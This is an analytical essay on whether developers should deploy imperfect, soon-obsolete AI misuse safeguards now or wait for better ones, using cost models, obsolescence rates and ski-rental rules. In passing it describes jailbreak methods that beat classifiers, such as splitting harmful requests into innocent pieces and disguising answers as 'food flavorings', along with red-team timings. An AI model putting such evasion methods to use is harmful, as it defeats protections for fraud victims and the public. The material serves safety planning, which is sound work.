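# When to deploy safety mitigations that may soon be obsolete

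## What the decision is

An AI safeguard, or mitigation, is a measure that reduces the chance or size of harm from an AI system. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a typical set for a chatbot: training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters on what users ask and what the model answers, identity checks, account bans, and cash rewards for anyone who reports a way around the other safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such measures useful but imperfect, and notes that there is little evidence of how well they work across real uses. Many of them also soon become obsolete. A developer may therefore have a safeguard that works only partly, and perhaps only for some months, while its engineers are still building a better one. It can deploy the weaker safeguard, try it on a small scale, or wait.

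### An example

Suppose a company runs a chatbot for the general public, and criminals have found a new use for it. They feed it a victim's leaked emails and ask for messages in the style of someone the victim trusts. The company reckons that this fraud costs victims $1 million a month. It has a filter that would stop part of it, though it expects the criminals to learn within months how to word requests that the filter misses. A better filter, which examines whole conversations, should be ready in six months. (The figures are imaginary.)

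The filter on hand is a stopgap, a safeguard that a developer deploys expecting something to replace or defeat it soon. The better filter is its successor. A safeguard's coverage is the share of expected harm it prevents while it works. If the stopgap would prevent $600,000 of the $1 million, its coverage is 60 percent. Coverage can differ a good deal from the share of bad requests a safeguard blocks. A filter might stop nine attempts in ten but fail to prevent most of the losses, because nearly all the attempts it stopped came from unskilled amateurs.

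A safeguard's useful life is the time during which it prevents enough harm to justify its running cost. That life can end well before the filter fails completely. If computing and staff cost $100,000 a month, the company should keep the filter while its coverage is above 10 percent and switch it off below that.

The company must also spend, say, $400,000 to connect the filter to the product and train people to handle complaints, and it will not recover this installation cost if it withdraws the filter. Before deployment, the company can still avoid the cost, so it should count it when deciding whether to deploy. After deployment, the cost is sunk and should not affect whether the company keeps the filter. Money already spent on developing the filter is also sunk and should not affect the choice today.

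Two further costs trade off against each other. The cost of delay is the harm that the safeguard would have prevented while the developer waits. In the example it is $600,000 for the first month and somewhat less for each later month, because the criminals might have beaten the filter by then anyway. The cost of haste is the damage done by shipping a safeguard before testing it enough. The filter might crash under load, or refuse to help bank staff who want to know what the fraudulent messages look like. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a more serious example, in which a virology filter meant to stop bioterrorists may also hinder students and disease researchers. Even a well-tested filter will refuse some legitimate users, so only the refusals that more testing would have prevented count as a cost of haste. The rest are part of the cost of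 running the filter.

Two filters from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, fit this pattern fairly well. Both target jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safety training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (February 2025) described a prototype that had withstood thousands of hours of attempts to break it but refused too many harmless requests, and an updated version with much milder side effects. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, but raised computing costs by 23.7 percent and the refusal rate on harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the successor, says these burdens made the earlier system less practical to deploy.

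The successor came about eleven months after the original. It adds roughly 1 percent to computing costs, and in a month of live traffic it refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries. By then Anthropic had also found two kinds of attack that got past the older filters. One splits a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, scattered through computer code for instance, and has the model put them together. The other has the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". The newer system is plainly better with hindsight, but someone choosing in February 2025 had none of these figures and did not know when it would arrive. The 4.4 percent also comes from test attacks, so it does not measure the filter's coverage in the sense used above.

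### The four actions

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm deciding when to adopt a fast-improving AI technology. The firm can deploy, run a pilot, or wait. A safeguard developer has the same choices, but can wait in two very different ways.

**Full deployment** means switching the filter on for every user. The company pays the whole sunk cost, gets the coverage immediately, and accepts any faults its tests missed.

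**Pilot.** A pilot is a limited deployment that a developer makes mainly to learn and can abandon with little loss. The company might run the filter on 5% of its traffic, or let it flag requests for a month without blocking any. In Tewari's model, a firm earns nothing from operations during a pilot and can lose at most what the pilot costs. A safeguard pilot differs slightly because it can protect the traffic it covers, and because it can wrongly block real people, whose trouble should be counted as part of the loss.

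**Wait with an interim restriction.** The company holds back the filter and limits access to the chatbot in the meantime, perhaps by letting only verified customers upload email. A restriction is also a safeguard, but it needs little development. It may prevent more harm than either filter, though it blocks legitimate uses along with fraud. Clymer and colleagues reserve it for extreme cases. The developer in their hypothetical first tries to repair a failing safeguard, and restricts access to the model if repair will not keep the estimated risk below a fixed limit.

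**Wait with nothing in place.** The chatbot stays as it is until the successor arrives.

Developers can combine these options. In April 2026 Anthropic was limiting the release of its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its cybersecurity abilities. The company first tried its new filters against cyber misuse on Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model with weaker cyber abilities. Its stated aim was to learn enough to release models of the Mythos class broadly. Anthropic also invited security professionals with legitimate work to apply for a verification programme, which should reduce the harm from wrong refusals. It is less certain how far the lessons carry over to stronger models, since a weaker model presumably attracts less determined attackers.

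Waiting to deploy a mitigation is a choice that can leave people exposed to harm. In Tewari's model, a firm that waits commits no capital, and its worst possible outcome is zero. But if the company with the chatbot waits with nothing in place, fraud victims lose about $20,000 a day that the filter would have saved them, at least at first. The company may never see a bill for these losses because they fall on other people. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of pauses in AI development, contains the same trade-off. Waiting for later gains leaves people unprotected from earlier hazards, and is worthwhile only if the extra protection at the end is large enough. An interim restriction reduces the losses during the wait, but it also stops honest users from doing some of their work.

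A delay should also include work that makes deployment safer. Six weeks of testing the filter on real traffic will reduce the harm from rushing it out, but six weeks in an approval queue will not, even though the fraud losses are the same in both cases.

### Safeguards and model releases

The decision concerns safeguards for a model that is already in use or due on a known date. When to release a model is a separate question. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) covers the most extreme case of that question, which is how long people now alive should want to wait for safety research before anyone launches an AI far beyond human ability.

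The distinction matters because delaying a release postpones the model's benefits and dangers together, while delaying a safeguard postpones only the protection and leaves the dangers in place. An argument for caution about releases therefore does not carry over to safeguards, and may well support deploying them sooner. The two decisions overlap in the case of an interim restriction, which partly undoes a release. They also overlap in the rules of Clymer and colleagues, under which a developer does not release a model if its estimated risk, with safeguards included, is above the limit.

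### Why a few months matter

The danger from AI can grow considerably during a six-month wait for a better safety measure, while in many other industries the danger would change little. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates how quickly this length is doubling for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. The institute's estimate was 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, in February 2026. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends.

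Over a six-month wait, task length grows by a factor of about 1.7 if it doubles every 8 months, and about 2.4 if it doubles every 4.7 months. A developer who planned in November 2025 with the best official figure would have been using too slow a trend within three months.

These estimates are rough. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and few humans have been timed on them. The institute also caps the amount of text a model may process per task, so its results understate what the models can do. Other measurements also put the doubling time at a matter of months. AISI derives 4.2 months for software tasks since late 2024, based on results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The firm Lyptus Research found 5.7 months for offensive cyber tasks since 2024, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers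 find*.

Progress has continued since. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports on the institute's hardest simulated network, which has stronger defences than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result shows the attack capability those safeguards need to block.

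Rising capability increases what an attacker can do with each success, which makes delay more harmful even if the filter holds up. None of this measures how long a filter lasts. Whether the filter also fails sooner depends on what defeats it.

Defences also change quickly. Clymer and colleagues suppose that a developer retrains its filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that prompt injection attacks had become less successful against each year's new models, though attackers who had ten tries still got through about half the time. It also notes that the pace of development leaves little time to test safeguards under realistic conditions. A developer who wants solid evidence before acting may find that the evidence applies to a model that has already been replaced.

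### Expected value and the obsolescence rate

Comparing the four actions requires two calculations. The first is expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A 10 percent chance of a $2 million loss has an expected cost of $200,000, so eliminating that risk is worth $200,000 to a developer. A safeguard that halves the chance is worth $100,000, before its own costs. Expected harm can also be measured in units other than dollars. Clymer and colleagues, who define their risk limit as an expected amount of harm, suggest deaths per year.

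The other is the obsolescence rate, the chance per unit of time that a working safeguard stops being useful. Say the fraud filter has a one-in-four chance of failing in any month, however long it has already lasted. Of a hundred such filters, 75 would still work after one month, about 56 after two, 42 after three and 32 after four. When the rate is constant, the expected useful life is one divided by the rate, here four months. A few long-lived filters pull that average up, and fewer than a third last longer than four months, so a developer should not plan on having that long.

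A constant rate is a simplification, and it can mislead badly. Bostrom applies the same division to human life. A healthy person in their early twenties has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying in a given year, and if that chance never rose, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. In reality, the risk rises with age. A filter's risk of failure may also rise as attackers study it, or it may fall once the filter has survived the first attacks. A constant rate is still a reasonable starting point when a developer has little data, because it requires only one number.

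### What the developer must estimate

To choose among the four actions, a developer needs at least a rough figure for each of these:

- the expected harm per month with no safeguard, and how fast it is growing
- the coverage of the stopgap and of the successor
- the obsolescence rate of each
- the successor's arrival date, with an honest allowance for slippage
- the sunk cost and the running cost of each, including the legitimate users whom even a well-tested version would refuse
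- the upgrade capture of the stopgap, meaning the share of later improvement that it can absorb without a rebuild
- the cost of haste if the stopgap ships today, and how quickly further testing would bring it down
- the price of a pilot, and the chance that its results would change the decision
- the harm that an interim restriction would prevent, and the legitimate use it would take away

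## Comparing a stopgap now with a better safeguard later

The value of a stopgap depends on what it achieves each month, what it costs to install, and how long it stays in service. The net monthly benefit, b, is the harm it prevents in a month minus its running cost. The one-off cost, I, is the sunk cost of installation plus the expected cost of haste. The obsolescence rate is λ (lambda), and the discount rate, r, is the share of its value that a benefit loses for each month it is delayed.

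Even an easily evaded safeguard can do more good than harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the release of open-weight AI systems, which anyone can download and alter. Skilled users can remove the safeguards, but casual offenders often will not. In the linear version of the paper's model, including safeguards is worthwhile if the misuse they deter outweighs the friction they add for people doing defensive work, after accounting for any other lost benefits and any irreversible harm.

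### The value with no successor

If a working stopgap has a constant chance of failing, the chance that it still works after t months is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. The expected benefit at that point is b × e^(−λt), and discounting multiplies it by e^(−rt). Adding this up over all future months gives b/(r + λ). Subtracting the installation cost leaves:

value = b/(r + λ) − I

The two rates enter in the same way, because a distant benefit counts for less both when it comes late and when the filter may be gone by then. Economists value companies with nearly the same formula. The scientific background to the Nobel Prize (2025) in economics describes a firm that faces a constant chance of losing its market to a better product. The firm's value today is this period's profit plus the discounted value of the same firm next period, multiplied by its chance of surviving. Solving that equation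 gives the profit divided by the sum of the interest rate and the replacement rate. (The result also has a factor of one plus the interest rate, because the firm collects its first profit immediately.)

This invented example uses a different filter from the one in the fraud case above. Without the filter, harm runs at $400,000 a month. The filter prevents 60 percent of it, or $240,000. Running the filter and wrongly blocking users costs $90,000 a month, so b is $150,000. Installation costs $600,000. The filter's expected life is six months, so λ is one-sixth per month.

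Without discounting, the filter's expected benefit is $150,000 × 6 = $900,000, or $300,000 after subtracting the installation cost. It breaks even at an expected life of I/b, or four months. The rest of the example leaves out discounting because it matters little over such short periods. Even a steep rate of 1 percent a month lowers the filter's net value only to about $249,000.

Some other simplifications matter more. The calculation assumes that the company switches the filter off as soon as it fails, but each month the company didn't notice the failure would waste $90,000. It also assumes that harm stays constant. If the net benefit grew by 5 percent a month, the company should subtract that growth rate from λ, and the filter would be worth about $686,000. The baseline is a chatbot with no safeguards. If the company would otherwise restrict access, b should include only what the filter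 adds beyond the restriction.

### The value with a successor on the way

Suppose a successor will replace the stopgap at time T. The sum then stops at T, and without discounting the value becomes:

value = (b/λ)(1 − e^(−λT)) − I

The term in the second bracket is the chance that the stopgap would have failed by T anyway. For the invented filter, the results are:

| Successor arrives | Expected benefit until then | Value after installation cost |
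|---|---|---|
| Month 2 | $255,000 | −$345,000 |
| Month 5 | $509,000 | −$91,000 |
| Month 8 | $663,000 | +$63,000 |
| Month 12 | $778,000 | +$178,000 |
| Never | $900,000 | +$300,000 |

A filter that looked like a good investment loses about $91,000 if its successor arrives in five months. To break even, the filter must earn back $600,000 of its possible $900,000. The successor must therefore arrive no sooner than 6 × ln 3, or about 6.6 months, when the filter has a two-thirds chance of having failed.

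The successor's arrival date is rarely certain, and uncertainty makes the stopgap worth less even if the average date stays the same. In the table, a successor that arrives three months early, at month 2, reduces the stopgap's benefit by $254,000. One that arrives three months late, at month 8, adds only $154,000, because the filter has often failed by then. An even chance of either date therefore lowers the expected benefit by about $50,000 compared with a certain arrival at month 5.

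The loss is larger if the arrival date follows an exponential distribution, where the successor is equally likely to arrive in any month, however long the company has already waited. With a mean of five months, the arrival rate is one-fifth per month. The stopgap leaves service when it fails or is replaced, and the two rates add up to 11/30 per month. Its expected time in service is therefore 30/11, or about 2.7 months, compared with 3.4 months when the arrival date is certain. It needs four months to pay for itself, so its value falls to about −$191,000. It would break even under this distribution if the mean arrival date were 12 months away.

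Few engineering projects closely follow this distribution, which implies an 18 percent chance that the successor is ready within the first month. With a realistic schedule that averages five months, the value is probably between −$91,000 and −$191,000. Still, a company that puts the average date into the formula will overvalue its stopgap.

### Whether a short life is an objection

Engineers may object that a safeguard is not worth installing because a better one will soon make it obsolete. Whether they are right depends on how the stopgap affects the better safeguard.

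Suppose the company will install the successor at month 5, at the same cost, whether or not it deploys the stopgap now. The successor's benefits are then the same under both plans and cancel out of the comparison. The stopgap's value is the harm it prevents before month 5, minus its costs. That value is −$91,000 whether the successor is slightly better than the stopgap or close to perfect. Under this condition, the stopgap's short life matters only through its effect on the interim benefit, which can be large even for a filter that will not last.

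A filter with twice the original filter's net benefit ($300,000 a month) and half its expected life (three months) would also bring in $900,000 if no successor came. With a successor at month 5, however, the shorter-lived filter is worth about $130,000 while the original loses money, because the shorter-lived one provides more of its benefit before the replacement arrives. A filter with the original net benefit but an installation cost of $50,000 would be worth installing even if it lasted only two weeks on average.

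Epidemiologists have studied a similar choice between a weaker measure now and a stronger one later. Bartsch, Lee and colleagues simulated the spread of Covid-19 through the US population, according to *Study suggests waiting for a more effective vaccine means more hospitalizations* (2021), a news item from CUNY's public health school. In one scenario, a vaccine that prevents 50 percent of infections becomes available when 10 percent of people have had the disease. Waiting for a vaccine that prevents 80 percent, but arrives when 40 percent of people have had the disease, leads to 15.6 million more cases, 1.5 million more hospitalisations, and an extra $33 billion in medical costs and lost productivity. The result probably overstates the benefit of deploying a misuse filter early, because each infection prevented also prevents others, and most fraud does not spread that way.

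Fading value also matters little in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which compares possible dates for a single 12-month pause devoted to safety research. Its reference scenario is an 18-month run of AI development with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible loss of human control. If half of what the lab learns loses its value over the run, the best date for the pause moves from the start to month 2.1, but the later date lowers the risk by only 0.03 percentage points more. Waiting helps noticeably only if safety research also becomes three times as productive during the run. The best start is then month 9.2, and the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points instead of 44.8. These numbers rest on forecasters' judgments, so they illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence about its size. The lab in this scenario can pause only once, so it has more reason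 to wait than a developer who can install both a stopgap and its successor.

The condition that the stopgap leaves the successor alone often fails in practice, for at least three reasons.

The people building the successor may also have to install the stopgap. If that delays the successor, the company should subtract the protection lost during the delay from the stopgap's benefit. An overstretched safety team makes this problem worse, but hiring a contractor to install the stopgap might remove it.

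A stopgap filter can lock an organization in, because its supplier contract, appeals process and trained staff can all make it more expensive to replace. Managers may also cut the successor's budget once the filter is in place. These effects are easy to miss because they appear months after the decision.

Attackers can practise on a deployed filter, and some of what they learn will also work against its successor if the two are built in a similar way. But the developer also learns from deployment and can use those lessons to improve the successor.

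The dependence can also favour the stopgap, for instance if the successor can reuse parts of it. In each case, knowing that the stopgap will soon be obsolete is not enough to decide whether to deploy it. The calculation should also include an estimate of how much the stopgap changes when the successor arrives, what it costs, or how long it stays useful.

### Deciding without probabilities

Sometimes a developer has no defensible estimate of when the successor will arrive. Computer scientists study this kind of choice as the ski-rental problem, in which a skier who doesn't know how many times she will ski can either rent skis for each trip or buy a pair. *On Capital Investment* (Azar, Bartal and colleagues, 1999) states that the best fixed rule for limiting the worst case is to buy when the rent paid so far equals the purchase price.

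For the invented filter, the "rent" is the $150,000 net benefit the company forgoes each month without the filter, and the purchase price is the $600,000 installation cost. The rule is to wait four months (the break-even life, I/b) and then install. If the successor arrives in month 3, the company has lost $450,000, less than the filter would have cost. If it arrives after month 4, the company has lost $600,000 by waiting and spent another $600,000 on the filter. With perfect foresight, it would have installed the filter on the first day and paid only $600,000.

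So the company never pays more than twice the lowest possible cost. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024) notes that no rule with a fixed date can guarantee less. This is because, whatever the date, the successor may arrive just after the company installs the filter. If that happens at month 2, the company has paid $900,000 when it could have lost only $300,000. At month 6, it has paid $1.5 million when $600,000 would have been enough.

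Choosing the date at random improves the guarantee on average, to about 1.58 times the lowest cost. But *Controlling Tail Risk in Online Ski-Rental* (2023) points out that the best random rule exceeds twice the lowest cost more than a third of the time. Few companies would also want to tell fraud victims that the date of their protection was chosen at random.

The guarantee so far leaves out costs the company bears with or without the filter. The Bahncard problem, named after a German railway pass that discounts every ticket for a fixed period, is a closer match. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for the Bahncard Problem* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes Fleischer's rule for buying the pass. The traveller buys it once the full-price tickets from the last validity period add up to C/(1 − β), where C is the price of the pass and β is the share of the fare still payable with it. Under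 this rule, the traveller pays at most 2 − β times the lowest possible cost.

With the filter, the company still bears $160,000 of harm and $90,000 of running costs each month, or 62.5 percent of the original $400,000. If the filter lasted exactly six months, the company would install it under Fleischer's rule after $1.6 million of harm, which again takes four months. But the guarantee improves to 1.375 times the lowest total cost, because much of that total is unavoidable.

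Unlike a pass, however, a filter has no known expiry date. Attackers might beat it the day after installation, even if the same filter would have lasted for months had the company installed it earlier. The guarantee does not cover that case or a series of successors. Azar and colleagues extend the problem to a factory that can buy better machines as they come on the market. If machines that are cheaper to run always cost more to buy, their method keeps total costs within 6.83 times the minimum. If new machines can be cheaper both to buy and to run, no fixed multiple holds for every possible sequence of machines. Software safeguards may well fall into the second case, since a team that has installed one filter may find the next one easier to install.

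A rough forecast can help even if the company does not fully trust it. Kumar and colleagues give a rule that lets the company choose how much to trust the forecast. At a middle setting, the company would install the stopgap after two months if its engineers expect the successor to take at least four, and after eight months if they expect it sooner. Its cost would be at most 1.5 times the lowest possible if the forecast is right, and at most three times if the forecast is badly wrong.

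Kim and Fan (2026), in *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice*, start from a full set of probabilities instead of a single date. They calculate the best buying date from those probabilities, then move it into a safe range if it falls outside. At the same setting, the range for this filter would be roughly two to eight months. In one of their examples, a skier has an 80 percent chance of skiing for one day and a 20 percent chance of skiing for five. Renting costs 1 a day and buying costs 3. Buying immediately costs 3 and never buying costs 1.8 on average, but renting on the first day and buying on the second costs only 1.6. Something similar may hold for a successor that will probably ship next month but will take much longer if it misses that date. The company can wait a month and install the stopgap if the date slips. (The gain from keeping the decision open in this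 way is an example of option value.)

Ski-rental rules limit regret in the worst case, but they can do poorly on average. If no successor is expected, installing the hypothetical filter today has the higher expected value, while the basic rule would leave users exposed for four months. The rule also counts $1 lost by a victim as equal to $1 spent by the company, which not everyone will accept. It is best kept for cases where the company cannot estimate the dates.

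### Rare but very large harm

The invented example counts only routine losses. Suppose the chatbot also had a 1 in 10,000 chance each month of helping someone disable a payment network, causing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm from this would be $1 million a month, two and a half times the routine losses. If the filter prevented a fifth of that harm, b would rise from $150,000 to $350,000. With a successor due at month 5, the filter would then be worth about +$587,000 instead of −$91,000.

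If the chance were 1 in 100,000 a month, the filter would still lose about $23,000. It breaks even at roughly 1 in 74,000. The company can't tell from past incidents whether the actual chance is higher or lower than that, because even at 1 in 10,000 a month, the first case would take more than 800 years to occur on average. The company will have to rely on expert judgment and on tests of what the model can do, and should check whether its choice changes across the plausible range of probabilities.

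It should also estimate coverage separately for the rare harm, because a filter that stops most petty fraud may stop no one who could bring down a payment network. If it stops none of them, the $10 billion adds nothing to b. A rare harm can also count against the stopgap, for example if the filter might block hospital staff during an emergency.

Some harms are too large to express sensibly in dollars. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk from each leading AI company at 1 percent a month. A company at that limit would pose a risk of about 4.9 percent over a five-month wait. A stopgap that removed a tenth of the monthly risk would lower this by about half a percentage point, which would justify almost any installation cost. The stopgap is also more valuable here than the formula implies, because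 the successor's benefits depend on avoiding catastrophe until it arrives and so no longer cancel out of the comparison.

The ski-rental rule also works poorly for rare harms if the company counts only the losses it has seen, since these may stay at zero until the disaster happens. It would have to count expected losses instead, which requires estimating the probability of disaster, which it was trying to avoid.

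## Estimating how long a safeguard will last

Whether the hypothetical filter was worth installing depended heavily on its expected life of six months. A developer with a real filter has to estimate its life from little evidence, and it helps to start with what would make the filter obsolete.

A safeguard may become obsolete because attackers learn to defeat it, because the threat outgrows it, or because a better safeguard replaces it. The threat can outgrow a safeguard if the model becomes capable of harm that the designers did not plan for, or if attackers can get the same help from a model with no safeguards. The obsolescence rate, λ, should include the first two causes but not replacement, which the calculation already counts through the successor's arrival date, T. Waiting to deploy affects the first two causes very differently from each other.

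### Two clocks

Attackers learn about a filter largely by trying to get past it. If that is what makes the filter obsolete, its useful life begins at deployment, and leaving it unused for three months doesn't shorten that life. Other causes of obsolescence, such as improvements in rival models and newly published attacks, continue whether or not the company has deployed the filter.

Suppose the invented filter lasts exactly six months, brings in a net $150,000 a month and costs $600,000 to install. No successor is coming.

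| What ends the filter's life | Value if installed today | Value if installed in three months |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to attackers | +$300,000 | +$300,000 |
| The calendar | +$300,000 | −$150,000 |

On the exposure clock, waiting only moves the six months of protection to a later date. If the net benefit is growing by 5 percent a month, the same six months are worth about 16 percent more when they start three months later. Doctors similarly hold back some antibiotics because bacteria become resistant to them through use. But if a successor arrives at month 8, the company can wait only two months before it starts to lose protection, worth $150,000 for each further month. On the calendar clock, a three-month wait uses up half the filter's life, and the remaining protection is worth less than the installation cost.

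Most filters probably age both with calendar time and with time since deployment. With constant rates and no successor, waiting w months to deploy multiplies the expected benefit by e^(−cw), where c is the part of λ that depends on calendar time. Suppose the filter's expected life is six months and each kind of aging accounts for half of λ, so c is one-twelfth per month. A three-month wait then lowers the expected benefit from $900,000 to about $701,000. If all of λ depended on calendar time, the same wait would lower it to about $546,000.

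Before deploying a filter, a developer can measure part of c, the decline in performance that comes with time. Each month, its testers can run the latest public attacks against the filter. Nobody outside the company has been able to practise on it, so any decline comes from general progress in attacks.

### What testers have found

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives the best-known figures on how hard safeguards are to beat. With the companies' cooperation, AISI's testers pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many kinds of forbidden request. They compared two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak the first and more than seven hours to jailbreak the second. The attacks had similar success rates, 98 and 89 percent. By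 the time of the report, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

This roughly 40-fold rise doesn't establish a trend, because it comes from one pair of models in one of the most heavily defended areas. The 10 minutes also includes little time spent discovering an attack, because the testers used a public one they already knew, whereas they had to invent one for the second model.

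Other comparisons in the same report show that the time needed to break a safeguard varies widely with the model and the type of harm. For the same category of request, testers needed about 30 minutes to break one recent model and about five hours to break another company's. One model took five hours to break for biological misuse but 10 minutes for another kind of harm. An open-weight model took 20 minutes. More capable models were not much harder to break, and differences in general capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the gains mainly to the effort companies put into their defences, so a developer that stops investing in them should not expect its next model to be safer just because it is more capable.

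Attackers also improve. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the AISI team that runs these tests, said the team had answered every advance by defenders with more sophisticated attacks. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once software does much of the searching, hours of expert time become a less stable measure of how hard a safeguard is to break.

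### Why testers' hours are not months of useful life

The safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic launched in June 2026, show how far the two measures can diverge. Before the launch, internal and outside teams, including AISI, spent thousands of hours attacking them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), none had found a universal jailbreak. Yet on 12 June, less than two weeks after launch, the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. It understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

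The safeguards were breached much sooner than one would have expected from the hours testers spent on them, but the breach did not clearly end their useful life. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had uncovered only a few minor software flaws, all previously known, which other public models could find without any bypass. One narrow bypass may leave most of a safeguard's coverage intact.

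How long a defence lasts also depends on how many people attack it, which hours of effort do not measure. A defence that takes an expert seven hours to beat could fail on its first day if several experts attack it, or last for months if none do. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its own staff to develop a similar attack. But once somebody publishes the method, a novice may need only minutes. How long a filter lasts therefore depends on how quickly working attacks spread, and a test that stops at the first success cannot measure that.

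The tests also score whether a model answers forbidden requests. They do not check whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them, so a successful jailbreak may cause less harm than its score suggests. The UK government press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stresses that the institute runs controlled tests and does not assess real-world risk.

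The time testers need to beat a safeguard can help rank safeguards by how long they will last. If the same team needs 10 minutes to beat one filter and seven hours to beat another, under similar conditions, the second will probably last longer. To estimate how many months longer, the developer needs records of what happened to earlier filters after launch.

### Repair after a breach

The formulas so far treat the first failure as final, but a developer that controls access to its model can often repair the filter. AISI lists faster discovery and repair of universal jailbreaks among the reasons some companies' safeguards improved.

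The Fable 5 case is one public example of how quickly a safeguard can be repaired. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported on 1 July, 19 days after the government's order, that a new classifier blocked the technique behind the order in more than 99 percent of cases. The engineering may have taken less time, since the company also had to settle the matter with the government. The 99 percent figure is for the reported technique, and variants may get past the classifier more often.

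Repair can change whether a filter is worth installing. Suppose that each time attackers beat the hypothetical filter, engineers can switch it off until they have fixed it, at $50,000 per repair. The filter still fails at a rate of one-sixth per month while it is working, repair times vary randomly around their average, and the successor arrives at month 5.

| Average time to repair | Value after installation cost |
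|---|---|
| 1 day | +$105,000 |
| 19 days | +$49,000 |
| 2 months | −$18,000 |
| No repair | −$91,000 |

The filter breaks even when repairs take about six weeks on average. Daily retraining, which Clymer and colleagues assume in their hypothetical safety case, would put the filter near the top of the table, provided the company notices each breach at once. Repair time starts when attackers get through, so a company that needs a month to notice a breach and a day to fix it belongs in the lower half of the table.

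The table also assumes that each repair leaves the filter as hard to beat as before, which is optimistic if attackers have found a weakness in the basic design and can keep producing variants of their attack. For a maintained filter, λ should therefore count only the failures that engineers cannot fix with reasonable effort. Repairable failures reduce the filter's average coverage, and including them in λ makes a well-maintained filter look far more short-lived than it is.

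### Limits set by the calendar

Repairing a safeguard does little once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The policy researcher Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, explains why this tends to happen quickly. Training the best model costs more each year, but the cost of reproducing any given level of performance falls. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner calls the time between the first warning of a dangerous capability and its wide availability the "adaptation buffer". Society can use this time to prepare, for example by making power grids more secure or stockpiling protective equipment.

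A safeguard on a company's own model can keep a given capability away from determined attackers for, at most, roughly as long as open-weight models take to catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated this gap in July 2026 by matching each open-weight model with the closed model that performed about as well, then counting the months between their releases. On short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at the time, matched models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier, though AISI had fewer of these tests and gives them less weight. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to 10 months.

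The gap has not clearly narrowed since. AISI concludes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) that the four-to-seven-month gap has broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro's developer released the model's weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5 came out. Barry finds a slightly longer gap in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using a combined index of cyber tests.

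Measures of general ability give shorter gaps. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found an average gap of four months for models released in early 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the leading open-weight model 93 days behind on 3 December. A developer should plan around the figure for the harm it is trying to prevent, which is currently four to seven months for cyber misuse.

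The time before an equivalent model without safeguards appears is counted from the original model's release, whether or not its own safeguard is ready. If the equivalent appears after five months and the company spends the first three testing its filter, the filter can keep that capability from determined attackers for only two months. Some criminals will keep using the familiar chatbot after that, so the filter's coverage will probably decline gradually. Price is unlikely to keep many of them there, since GLM-5.2 cost about $6 per task in AISI's July tests, compared with $15 for the closed model it matched.

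Toner's argument applies to a fixed level of capability. Each time a company carries its filter over to a new model, the filter restricts access to a more dangerous capability that no open model has yet, so the months until open models catch up start again. How long the filter lasts then depends on how well it fits the new model. A developer should therefore state whether its estimate is for the filter software, which can last for years, or for the protection of one capability, which runs out in months.

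A short buffer can still be worth having. When Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave selected defenders a head start, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that a comparable open-weight model had arrived. In the researchers' simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its own tests of earlier open-weight models. Toner warns that if AI advances fast enough, the buffer may be too short for the necessary preparations, however well governments use it.

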